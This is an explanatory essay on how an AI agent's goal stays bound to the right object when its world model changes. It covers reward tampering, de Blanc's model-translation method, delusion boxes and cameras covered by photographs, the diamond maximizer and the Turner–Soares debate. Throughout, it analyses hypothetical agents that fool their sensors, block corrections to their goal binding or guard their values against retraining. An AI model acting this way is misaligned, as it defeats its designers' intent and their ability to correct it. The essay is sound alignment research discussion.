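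*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines this idea as belief-based rewards. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, a summary of what the agent has inferred from its history. The paper shows that a change of model can change what the function rewards, even without tampering. One model might store 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of state 1 will now encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

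Everitt and colleagues compare two ways for an agent to plan around such changes. If the agent takes into account that it will choose later actions using a later model, it may have a reason to protect its present model from being updated. If it plans as though it will always use its present model, it has no reason to influence the later one. The result for the second design assumes that the reward function stays the same and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out belief states that the function misinterprets. The second design therefore removes the incentive to tamper with the model but still needs a correct binding.

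### Would the agent rewrite its own goal?

Hibbard's Proposition 4 states that his self-modifying agent will not replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. At each step, the agent chooses an action together with the policy it will follow from then on. It values each such pair by the utility it expects under its present utility function.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to some other policy were strictly better than keeping the current one. Then after at least one possible next percept, the other policy would have to pick a better pair than the current policy. But the current policy by definition picks the best pair after every history, so no other policy can do better. The proposition assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only when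 the new one is strictly better.

The last assumption matters a good deal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even of an agent that doesn't foresee how a rewrite will change its later actions. Such an agent is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. They prove the stronger result that if an agent foresees these effects and judges them by its current utility function, any rewrite it makes leaves its behaviour optimal by its original goal, however it chooses between equally good actions. By contrast, an agent that scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then does best to install one that always returns the maximum. They add that their theorem doesn't rule out an agent altering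 the percepts that its utility function takes in.

Proposition 4 doesn't protect the model or the binding either. Hibbard explains that an agent can't evaluate a better model by looking forward, because it would have to predict the results with the model it is about to replace. Its design makes it learn the better model automatically by looking back over its history. When the model changes, the design may also match the specification to a variable in the new model. The goal can therefore move from $s$ to $o$ while the wording of the specification stays the same and Proposition 4 is still satisfied.

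An agent that foresaw this change might try to prevent it. If its goal refers to $s$, it has a reason to block the update, because a future self that copies its guesses into the sensor will earn 0.5 by the current goal instead of 0.875. But if its goal already refers to $o$, it has a reason to block the correction, because a future self that guesses honestly will earn 0.875 by that goal instead of 1. Before the agent in the variation discovers the switch, its model has only one variable, so it can't represent the difference and has no reason to block either change. After the split, it will have a reason to defend whichever binding it adopted.

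*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* discusses a general form of this conflict. A utility function computed from a learned model only approximates what the designers intended, so the agent should update it as the model improves. But the agent may calculate that it would score higher on its current approximation if it removed these updates from its own design. One remedy in the book is to learn the model in a preliminary stage, in which the learning agent only watches while many simpler agents act. Holding the model fixed from then on would also keep the goal tied to the same variable. This helps if the model already distinguishes the object from the sensor reading, but it may not do so if nobody tampered with a sensor during the preliminary stage.

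### Scoring plans and aiming the goal

The agents in Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) also score predicted histories with their current utility function. Everitt and Hutter later compared this design with ordinary reinforcement learning. Dewey calls the agents observation-utility maximizers, which is slightly misleading here because their utility functions take the whole history of actions and percepts as input.

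Dewey also allows the agent to be uncertain about its goal. It has a pool of possible utility functions, and the probability of each depends on what the agent has observed. The value of a history is then

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

For the agent with the undiscovered switch, the pool might contain one function that refers to $s$ and another that refers to $o$. Its sensor record gives no reason to prefer either, so the agent would need other evidence, such as how its designers behave when they see it using the switch.

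Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) distinguishes the problem that Dewey's design solves from the one it leaves unsolved. Its sequel, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, explains that the "easy problem of wireheading" is that an agent will manipulate whatever system supplies its rewards. Dewey's design removes that incentive by evaluating plans with the current utility function. The "hard problem" is to point that function at the right thing. If the function measures how much a human likes a plan, for instance, the agent may be able to manipulate the human.

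The sequel applies the distinction to goals about the environment, using a design close to Hibbard's. An AI system learns a physical model of the world, and separately learns to classify states of that model as "building a bridge" or not. If the model changes, the system relearns the classifier from the original examples. A video screen could fool a system trained on camera images, but not this one, because playing a video doesn't involve physically building anything. But people labelled the original examples, so the hypothesis that the goal is "whatever was labelled as a bridge in training" fits them at least as well as the intended one. No further example can rule this hypothesis out, because that example would need a label different from the one people gave it.

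Demski tentatively suggests letting people judge the hypotheses directly, by asking them to classify imaginary cases, including worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. The agent with the switch would need to ask only one such question: if the switch is on, the hidden bit is 0 and the sensor shows 1, which value should the guess match? A designer could answer at once. It is harder to get the agent to describe its new variables in terms the designer understands, and to ask before acting on the answer it prefers.

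## The corridor: translating a goal by matching predictions

A designer can say what a goal refers to only if they understand the agent's new variables. The method de Blanc proposed in 2011 doesn't require that understanding. It compares the agent's old model with its new one, works out which states correspond, and transfers the utilities from the old states to the new ones. He imagined a programmer writing one model by hand and assigning utilities to its states. The procedure would then translate those utilities into a family of other models before anyone switched the agent on.

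### Maps in both directions

The method applies to finite-state models, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step, such a model takes in the agent's action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then outputs a percept, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. For each action $x$, a transition matrix $T^x$ lists the probabilities of the next state. An output matrix $A$ lists the probabilities of each percept. Each column of $T^x$ is the distribution over next states given one previous state, and each column of $A$ is the distribution over percepts given one current state.

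The old model has matrices $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new one has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. The translation is a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. It is stochastic, so a new state can count as half one old state and half another. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U \circ \phi$, which gives each new state the weighted average of the utilities of the old states it maps to. A second map goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.

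He wants the maps to depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have identical structure, $\phi$ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. The maps should let each model reproduce the other's predictions. To predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model with $\phi$, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The final prediction should be close to what $T_1^x$ gives directly. Similarly, $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, so that a new state and its old counterpart lead to nearly the same percepts.

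De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares an approximate distribution $Q$ with a true distribution $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is 0 when the two are equal, and it grows as $Q$ gives less probability to what actually happens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If $P$ is certain of one outcome, the divergence is just minus the logarithm of the probability that $Q$ gives to that outcome. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimizes

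$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each output term, so the matrices are the wrong sizes to multiply. In the text, he describes the output terms in the form above.

### Four squares become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

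De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. With some stretching, he would accept the square one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps changes that lower the sum. The search got stuck in several different places. The best of ten runs matched the squares as follows:

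| New square | Old square it counts as | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | Left end | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 |
| Third | Partly the second (0.503), partly the third (0.496) | 0 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 |
| Right end | Right end | 1 |

The goal therefore stays at the right end, as de Blanc had hoped.

The fit is not perfect. Suppose the agent moves right from the second of the five squares to the third. The translation maps the second square to the old second square, the old model predicts a move to the old third square, and $\phi^{-1}$ maps that back to the new third square with a probability of only 0.283. This prediction contributes $-\ln 0.283$, or about 1.26 nats, to the total mismatch. The total for de Blanc's published maps is about 6.9 nats, a figure he does not give.

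No maps could bring the score down to zero. After a move to the left, the old model allows only three squares, so it can supply only three translated predictions and mixtures of them. In the longer corridor, a move to the left leads with certainty to one of four squares, depending on where the agent started, so the translated predictions can't match all four outcomes exactly.

The right end is also an easy goal to translate, because it has its own percept. If the goal had been the old third square, the same map would give a utility of about 0.5 to the new middle square and 1 to the square on its right. We can't tell from de Blanc's example whether that would be correct.

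### A photograph in a cupboard

Every reading in de Blanc's corridor is accurate. The following extension, including its figures, is not from his paper.

Suppose the new model has a sixth state, in which the agent is a robot shut in a cupboard with a photograph of the right end taped over its camera, so the camera always reads "right end". In the old model, only the right-end square produces that reading. If $\phi$ gives the cupboard a weight $w$ on the old right end, the old model predicts the reading with probability $w$, so the output term for this state is $-\ln w$. The cupboard's utility is also $w$.

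| Weight on the old right end | Output term (nats) | Utility of the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 |

Judged by this term alone, the best translation gives the photograph full utility. The only value the term rules out completely is 0, which is the utility most designers would want the photograph to have.

The transition terms count somewhat against matching the cupboard to the old right end. A robot in the cupboard stays there whichever way it tries to move. A robot at the old right end also stayed in place when it tried to move right, but moving left took it to the next square. The old model therefore mispredicts what happens when a robot in the cupboard tries to move left.

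In this example the resistance is too weak. By a rough calculation, giving the cupboard a weight of 1 adds about 5 nats to the best total score. Splitting the weight equally between the two ends adds about 7, even though the left end stays put when the robot moves left. Even very large transition terms could not push $w$ to 0 while the output term was infinite there.

A programmer could soften the output term by including sensor errors in the old model. If the camera had wrongly shown "right end" on 1% of steps elsewhere in the old corridor, a weight of 0 would carry a penalty of about 4.6 nats and would at least be possible. Matching the cupboard to the right end would still carry a smaller penalty in this case. The translation can count a fooled camera as a mistake only if the old model can represent one.

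### A box that runs the old corridor

Unlike a photograph, a programmable delusion box can respond to the robot's moves. Suppose the robot programs the box to simulate the original four-square corridor. The robot's wheels stay still while the box tracks an imaginary position and shows the matching view.

If the robot compares the old model separately with the real corridor and with the simulation, the simulation matches better. Mapping each simulated square to its original makes every term zero, whereas the real corridor cannot score zero, and de Blanc's maps for it score 6.9. His requirement that models with identical structure should correspond exactly also favours the simulation.

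This advantage is not specific to corridors. An agent replaces its model because the old one did not fit the world, but it can program a box to fit the old model perfectly. The more the old model got wrong, the larger the simulation's advantage over the real world.

If a single new model contains both corridors, the result is less drastic. De Blanc's sum includes a term for every new state, so the translation cannot drop the real squares. Both right ends map to the old right end and get a utility of 1. The robot then has no reason to prefer the real one, so it chooses whichever is easier to reach. Starting from the left, it reaches the simulated right end in three moves and the real one in four. It could also program the box to start at the right end.

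Actions that control the box might provide evidence against it. If the old model treats the box's switch as doing nothing, it does not predict the change of view when the agent switches the box off. But switching the box on in the real corridor can also produce a change that the old model did not predict, so which corridor fits that model worse depends on what the box shows first.

Castro and Panangaden discuss trace equivalence in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Two states are trace equivalent if every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of observations from both, so an agent cannot tell them apart by watching. If the box simulates five squares instead of four, the simulated right end and the real right end are trace equivalent for a robot that only moves left and right. Armstrong (2018) applies a similar idea to whole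 environments in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. He shows that, over any finite number of turns, an environment with chance and hidden states has a deterministic equivalent. No combination of actions and observations can distinguish the two, so very different mechanisms can produce the same percepts.

Any rule that judges a translation only by how well it predicts percepts must treat states that predict the same percepts alike. De Blanc rejected goals about percepts, but his output terms let percepts help decide what the goal refers to. His method assumes that the possible percepts and actions stay the same when the model changes. This makes percepts a natural basis for a translation, but a delusion box controls them.

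A designer might instead require the goal to attach to whatever causes the reading. That would rule out the camera signal, but inside the box the cause of the reading is the box's record of the robot's imaginary position. The rule would have to refer to whatever causes the reading when nobody is interfering, and the agent would need to know what counts as interference.

### Objections to the method

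De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was not practical for large models. He left continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others, and hoped only to start work on the problem.

An online essay, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, restates the method and credits it with finding a correspondence that nobody supplied in advance. It also objects that finite-state models are a restrictive class, that de Blanc doesn't specify his algorithm clearly, and that nobody has analysed how long the search takes. It adds that utilities attached to single states can't express some ordinary preferences. For example, an agent that visits two states once each gets the same total in either order, even if it would prefer to visit the better one first.

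The restatement uses models in which the agent's state is not hidden, so it leaves out the output terms. This removes the direct reward for matching the photograph to the right end. The cupboard's transitions resemble those of the left end as much as those of the right. But the simulated corridor still fits perfectly, because it also copies the old transitions.

The essay's alternative starts from a list of what each old option turned out to be and to what degree. In its example, "land animals" turn out to be half mammals and half insects. The algorithm uses these fractions to transfer the old preferences, then resolves any contradictions. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the number of options. But someone has to provide the list. For the robot, this means stating to what degree the old "right end" was a place and to what degree it was a camera reading, which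 is the question the translation was supposed to answer.

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) credits de Blanc with being the first to define the problem but argues that it is several problems that need different methods. Some changes only make a model more or less detailed, while others alter the context in which a goal makes sense. De Blanc's corridor is a fairly clean test of the first kind. In the cupboard, an old sign of success no longer indicates success, so a good result in the corridor is weak evidence about the cupboard.

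### Newer work on matching concepts

Researchers who study neural networks face a matching problem similar to the robot's when they look for a familiar concept inside a trained network. One approach, causal abstraction, tests a proposed match by changing the part of the network that supposedly holds the concept and checking whether the output changes as a simple algorithm predicts. Intervening in this way is a stronger test than passive prediction.

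Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, which makes the test meaningless. They also found maps that passed the test perfectly for language models with random weights. De Blanc's maps are less flexible, since each is a single table of probabilities.

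Simple maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. They add one neuron that records the subject's gender and connects to nothing, so it can't affect the output. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the part of the network that controls the verb. When a researcher then intervenes through the map, changing the gender appears to change the verb. Using trained linear maps, they found such spurious features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful match. None of this work concerns an agent's goals, but it gives a reason to doubt that a more demanding behavioural test would be enough to bind a goal correctly.

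Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to carry over to another model, and one step of their proof applies directly to percepts. If a camera and a scale both provide evidence, another agent can explain the connection between them with any hidden variable that accounts for it, including the camera image itself or the scale reading. A concept that must be recoverable from every such model must therefore be recoverable from the camera image alone and from the scale reading alone. A box that controls both sensors can therefore fake any such concept.

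Even a perfect translation might not determine the goal. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result holds even when the developers and the agent use the same variables and nothing needs translating.

A more promising approach separates what is true from what a person believes after seeing the evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was grasping it. The paper proposes attributing the reward to the grasp the person believed had happened, instead of to what the hand actually did.

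They describe each course of events by a list of features, such as "ball grasped". One map gives the features that are present, and another gives the features a person believes are present after an observation. A translation into the person's concepts has to be compatible with both maps. De Blanc's sum doesn't distinguish between real and believed features. The cupboard can have the feature "in the cupboard" while its camera image leads an observer to believe "at the right end", and only the real feature counts towards the utility.

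The method requires a good model of what people believe, and it can leave some values undetermined. If every video of the misplaced hand convinces the viewer that the ball has been grasped, the viewer's feedback never shows how much they value a hand that is merely in front of the ball. A second camera could settle this by showing the gap between the hand and the ball. In general, the ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs across the available observations cover every combination of features that can occur. For the robot in the corridor, someone would need at least one view that shows it in the cupboard.

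## The diamond maximizer: finding a physical object in a changing world model

De Blanc's translation uses predicted percepts to help decide what a goal refers to. A designer could instead describe the object itself and have the agent look for it in whatever model it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the best-known test of this approach in *Diamond maximizer* (2015). He asked for a program that, given practically unlimited computing power, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could.

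### Why diamond?

Yudkowsky measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has, together with its electrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state:

$$U = \sum_i \tau_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the time that atom $i$ spends with four carbon neighbours, as a clock travelling with the atom would measure it.

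The definition has some odd consequences. Atoms on the surface of a crystal have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so one large diamond scores slightly more than the same carbon in many small ones. Lonsdaleite, a hexagonal relative of diamond, counts in full. In the hydrocarbon neopentane, one carbon atom in five counts. Yudkowsky accepts such cases, and any crisp definition, as long as whatever scores highest is something we would recognize as diamond.

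He chose diamond because it is much simpler than anything people usually care about. If nobody can write this program even with unlimited computing power, then the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goal can't come only from the complexity of human values.

The full problem has other difficulties because a real computer is part of the universe. The program has to reason about its own hardware, accidents that might destroy it, and other agents that can predict its choices. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove that AIXI fails in several such ways. Yudkowsky's simplified version, the unreflective diamond maximizer, avoids these difficulties. It runs on a computer outside the physical world, exchanges only actions and percepts with that world, and never meets an agent that predicts it. He thinks the main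 remaining difficulty is finding the diamonds in the agent's model.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky published his problem, divides this difficulty in two. Designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since something unknown may underlie quarks. Even if they do know the physics, they may not know how the agent's model represents it.

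### Why AIXI cannot have this goal

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and its designers can interpret only the programs' predicted percepts, which have the same format as the data from AIXI's webcam. A successful program may model the world accurately down to the atom, but there is no general rule for finding how many diamonds an arbitrary program represents.

In an extreme example from Arbital, a program might predict AIXI's percepts well by simulating a large universe in which a very intelligent civilization evolves, and then getting that civilization to do the predicting. To extract the number of diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, a utility function would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and locate something like the concept of diamond. Even then, the number would be available only if someone in the civilization had counted those diamonds.

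So the designers can identify only the predicted percepts, and the nearest goal they can write is for the webcam to show pictures of diamonds. AIXI could achieve this by building a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures. Putting the computer outside the physical world doesn't prevent this, because the webcam is still in it. The result resembles the delusion box, but here the goal was about percepts from the start, rather than becoming so when a concept split in two.

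### The agent that knows only atoms

Suppose the designers allow only hypotheses they can read. In Arbital's example, they know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei, so they restrict the agent to simulated universes of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A type-6 object with exactly four other type-6 objects on its list counts as diamond, and the agent can count these objects in any future it considers. A fixed rule converts the light falling on a simulated webcam into webcam data, so the agent can test its hypotheses against what it sees.

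This agent might well maximize diamond in a universe of classical atoms, but our universe isn't one. Once the agent has seen the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis it has that fits them is a classical universe containing an enormous computer, which is made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. We would find this absurd, but the agent has no better hypothesis.

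The agent's goal still refers to type-6 objects. On this hypothesis, a diamond in a jeweller's window is only a pattern in the computer's memory, so it doesn't count. The diamonds that count are outside the computer, in a world the agent has never observed. It isn't obvious what the agent would do to get more of them.

Its choices would be the same as those of an agent that believes in quantum universes but is indifferent to what happens in them. To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, an agent looks at the sign of

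$$\sum_H P(H)\,[U(a,H) - U(b,H)]$$

where $H$ ranges over its hypotheses. A hypothesis contributes nothing if its probability is zero, and also nothing if its utility is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent of the indifferent kind gives a probability of one in a million to the giant computer and the rest to ordinary quantum physics. Turning a mountain into diamond is worth nothing to it. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a single diamond outside the computer is worth $10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$ diamonds, so the agent prefers that.

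Neither real stones nor pictures of them satisfy this goal, which makes the failure quite different from redirection onto percepts:

| What the agent counts | A stone in our world | A picture shown to the webcam | A diamond outside the imagined computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of diamonds | Only while the webcam shows it | Yes | No |
| Type-6 objects | No | No | Yes |
| Six-proton nuclei with four such neighbours | Yes | No | Not in its model |

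An agent that values pictures has a reason to interfere with its webcam. The atomic agent doesn't, because fooling the webcam would add no type-6 objects anywhere. Its problem is that its goal kept exactly the same meaning while its world model changed. A designer who forbids all reinterpretation can keep a goal from shifting to the sensor's output, but the goal may then refer to nothing in the observed world.

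Designers today could write the goal in terms of quantum physics, but that assumes nothing more fundamental remains to be discovered. The problem would probably arise well before anyone discovers new physics, because a realistic agent can't model everything atom by atom. It might think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time.

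### When redefinition is legitimate

Most people would instead want the atomic agent to conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding but offers no formula for it.

A companion article, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should value Y as we valued X. It imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no basic heat, or they could decide that warm water is still warm and that they now know what warmth consists of. Consistency doesn't settle which response is right, because someone who stops valuing warmth is consistent too. The article directs its argument at people who haven't yet decided and would probably rather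 not end up valuing nothing.

Pärnpuu describes an agent that has the goal of finding someone's sister and learns that there is no sister. That agent would be right to give up. The atomic agent in effect treats the diamonds in our world like the sister, when it should treat them like the heat.

The same rule shouldn't justify binding "diamond" to the camera reading, because a diamond causes camera readings but doesn't consist of them. An agent whose new model contains both the stone and the camera can check this. If it imagines covering the lens, the reading changes but the stone stays. If it imagines removing the six-proton nuclei, no carbon remains. The nuclei also fill every other role that carbon atoms had in the old model, such as forming bonds, having weight and burning, whereas the reading only fills the role of predicting what the camera shows.

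This rule answers the argument for letting the goal move, which the record of past percepts could not do. But a designer has to build the rule in, and it needs a model that represents what things are made of. Arbital describes the lack of a formal theory of such multi-level models as a separate gap. The rule also depends on the old concept having been about stones. The section on the frog and the vat discusses whether a concept refers to an object or to some other link in the causal chain.

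Arbital mentions people who had lumped the heat of chili peppers together with the heat of a fire, and suggests that by default they might keep valuing both. But chili peppers feel hot because they contain a chemical that activates one of the body's heat receptors without warming anything. For someone who values a warm world, eating them is like putting a photograph over a camera's lens, because it changes the percept and not the world. Applying this default therefore requires first deciding whether "warmth" covered everything that felt warm.

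A milder question is whether carbon-14 should count, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same bonds. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but designers who had never heard of neutrons could not have answered the question. Choosing the boundary is partly a choice of values. Arbital compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where knowing all the facts about chimpanzee brains still leaves open how much we should care about chimpanzees.

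Even a clear ruling on whether carbon-14 counts has side effects, because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen. When an atom deep inside a crystal decays, it stops counting as diamond, and so do its four neighbours, which now have only three carbon neighbours each. A maximizer with Yudkowsky's definition would therefore prefer stable carbon for diamonds it meant to keep. The designers get diamonds whichever way they rule on carbon-14, but they may get none if the goal shifts to the camera's input.

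### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

Arbital discusses several ways to make the goal refer to diamonds after the model changes. One is to have the agent state its hypotheses in a language that its designers can read and that can describe any computable world. A dynamic Bayesian network, for example, represents a world as variables that influence one another over time. A designer can look in the network for the cause of a picture, which an arbitrary program doesn't clearly mark. The designers hope the best hypothesis will already contain diamond as a natural category, perhaps as number 803,844 in a long list.

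This remedy may not be enough, since the atomic agent failed even though its hypotheses were perfectly readable. If the language can't describe the real world naturally, the best hypothesis may again be a readable machine that simulates an unreadable one. A designer could also require hypotheses to resemble the patterns visible in the percepts, so that a dog-shaped patch of pixels leads to a dog-shaped object in the hypothesis. That might work for dogs, but it is less clear that it would work for protons, which have no visible shape to match.

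With a readable model, the designer still needs a rule for finding the right category. They might describe the structure of diamond and have a program search for it each time the model changes. Arbital roughly describes carbon as six things of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, sharing some of the first kind with four similar objects around it. A picture of a diamond doesn't have this structure, so the search should skip it.

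But the sketch fits only carbon-12, which has six electrons, six protons and six neutrons. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has an extra neutron. If an atom counts only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, about $0.989^5$, or 95%, of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would count. The agent would then have an unintended reason to purify its carbon. A detailed computer simulation of a diamond might also match the sketch if the search accepts patterns in a computer's memory as objects.

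### The causes of pictures, and distant simulators

The designers could avoid describing diamond by showing the agent labelled pictures and telling it to value whatever caused them. This rules out the camera reading but doesn't specify which of the pictures' causes the agent should value. The section on the strawberry and the vault covers other problems with learning goals from labels.

A stranger objection is usually attributed to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a scenario in which a very powerful intelligence somewhere else simulates many copies of our agent and gives them all the percepts that ours receives. If there are a million copies and our agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, the probability that it is the real one is about one in a million. The most probable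 cause of its percepts is then the simulator, which can make their supposed causes anything it likes. The simulator might do this to influence what our agent does with its part of the universe.

The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must reason about where its percepts come from. It must expect distant intelligences to have a motive for influencing it and to make decisions in a way that would lead them to try. And its goal must depend on its beliefs about causes. The intelligences don't have to exist, because the harm comes from the agent's beliefs about them.

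Christiano declined the credit, saying that others had seen the problem before he wrote about it. The article mentions an earlier and less general suggestion by Rolf Nelson. Christiano is also more optimistic than the article. He thinks an agent that keeps wrongly predicting it is in a simulation ought to learn to stop after the hundredth time, and he regards giving equal weight to every copy as a failure of learning. One reply in the discussion is that simulations may take so few resources that the distant intelligence really runs them. The agent's belief would then be correct, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave it in place.

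In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) examines the same threat to the mixture of programs that AIXI uses. He had dismissed it but came to think it has some force. The mixture has no built-in assumption that its predictions run on a computer inside the world it predicts, so a hypothesis needs bits to specify that the data come from a robot's sensors and not, for example, from the inside of a star. A hypothesis with simulators needs fewer of those bits, because simulators would copy only worlds with decision makers in them.

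For the simulators to succeed, their universe must also be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis loses weight as important moments pass without interference. Wyeth guesses that the mixture is probably safe from them in practice, which seems reasonable given these obstacles.

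If the objection succeeded, the goal would move past the stones to something further back in the causal chain, as it does in the atomic agent, rather than onto the agent's percepts. An instruction to value the cause of a reading can pick out something too close to the reading or too far back unless it also specifies how far back to go.

### Asking the programmers

An agent that finds several candidates for "diamond" could ask its programmers which one they meant. Arbital recommends this over averaging the candidates, especially if they lead to different plans. Averaging led the storeroom robot to choose the inflated photograph.

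The agent then has to find its programmers. If its goal describes them as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can't find them or the diamonds in that model. It could avoid this problem by identifying the programmers by the messages that arrive at a keyboard, but an agent that controls its own percepts can fake those messages too.

Christiano thinks this worry, and much of the wider problem, comes from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a definition directly into the agent's model. A more plausible agent would learn what "programmer" means from experience, and could use the same learning process again when its physics changed. He accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem, but finds this a strange way to attack it. His criticism seems right about goals written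 by hand. It is weaker when the new model distinguishes the object from the signal, because an agent relearning its goal from the same percepts could settle on either one.

Arbital treats the practical danger as fairly mild. If the agent's model changes slowly, or the changes leave some levels of description intact, programmers may be able to read each update and correct the goal as they go.

### Turner's proposal and Soares's reply

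*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes a possible training process instead of defining diamond. An AI system first learns a broad model of the world from data that includes many diamonds, and learns to act by imitating people. It then receives rewards for approaching diamonds and penalties for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. Turner expects this training to strengthen a tendency that depends on the system's existing concept of diamond. He calls such a tendency a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations.

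The system then trains on harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, each with a diamond at the end. Its world model keeps improving, but acting on its old concept of a diamond still earns reward, so training does little to replace that concept. Eventually the system understands its own training and protects its interest in diamonds, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds. It steers towards typical diamonds without needing an exact definition, much as people value friendship without being able to define it.

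Turner also argues that the system wouldn't look for an input that fools its own concept of diamond. A person who wants to spend time with friends doesn't plan to hallucinate them, because the plan, judged by what the person wants now, contains no friends. Dewey's agents are protected in the same way because they score plans with their current utility function. In both cases, the same mechanism would equally preserve a concept that had come to refer to the camera image.

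In Turner's story, the system ends up with several interests, including acquiring diamonds, being near them and seeing them. Turner expects acquiring to dominate, partly because the training includes gambles that reward the system for choosing the option with more diamonds on average. But an interest in seeing diamonds may give some small weight to the percepts themselves, and pictures of diamonds are easier to produce than diamonds. He also lists ontology change as an open question. A system that thinks it is a robot may discover that it is running on a server farm, and it is unclear what "near a diamond" would mean to it then.

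Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied a few days later. He doubted that training centred on diamonds would produce general intelligence, and thought that any training that did would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world. The system might also come to value glittering things, or being close to diamonds, instead of the diamonds themselves. Once it began to reflect on its conflicting interests, the result would depend on how it happened to resolve them, and the strongest interest during training might not survive.

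Turner answered that chess and mazes do require thinking, and that a system can have other interests besides diamonds. If its interest in diamonds is strong when it settles its values, he argued, it should reject any set of values that would lead to no diamonds. He granted that the right interest might fail to form, but saw this as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

Turner and Soares were partly solving different problems. Turner wanted a system that makes a lot of diamonds, and he thinks a pure maximizer is an unnatural goal to aim for. Soares wanted to know how to reliably give a mind a chosen goal, and thought Turner's training would teach us little about that even if it succeeded. On ontology change, Turner's best point is that early training can make a concept useful before the system can manipulate its own inputs. This depends on early lessons lasting, and a commenter on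 his essay suggests that they may matter less in very large networks, where each update changes the network only slightly.

### Recent work on identifying concepts

Language models have made part of the problem easier. They can correctly describe diamond, including its crystal structure, so a system built around a language model starts with a usable concept of it. The designers still have to connect the system's goal to that concept and keep it connected.

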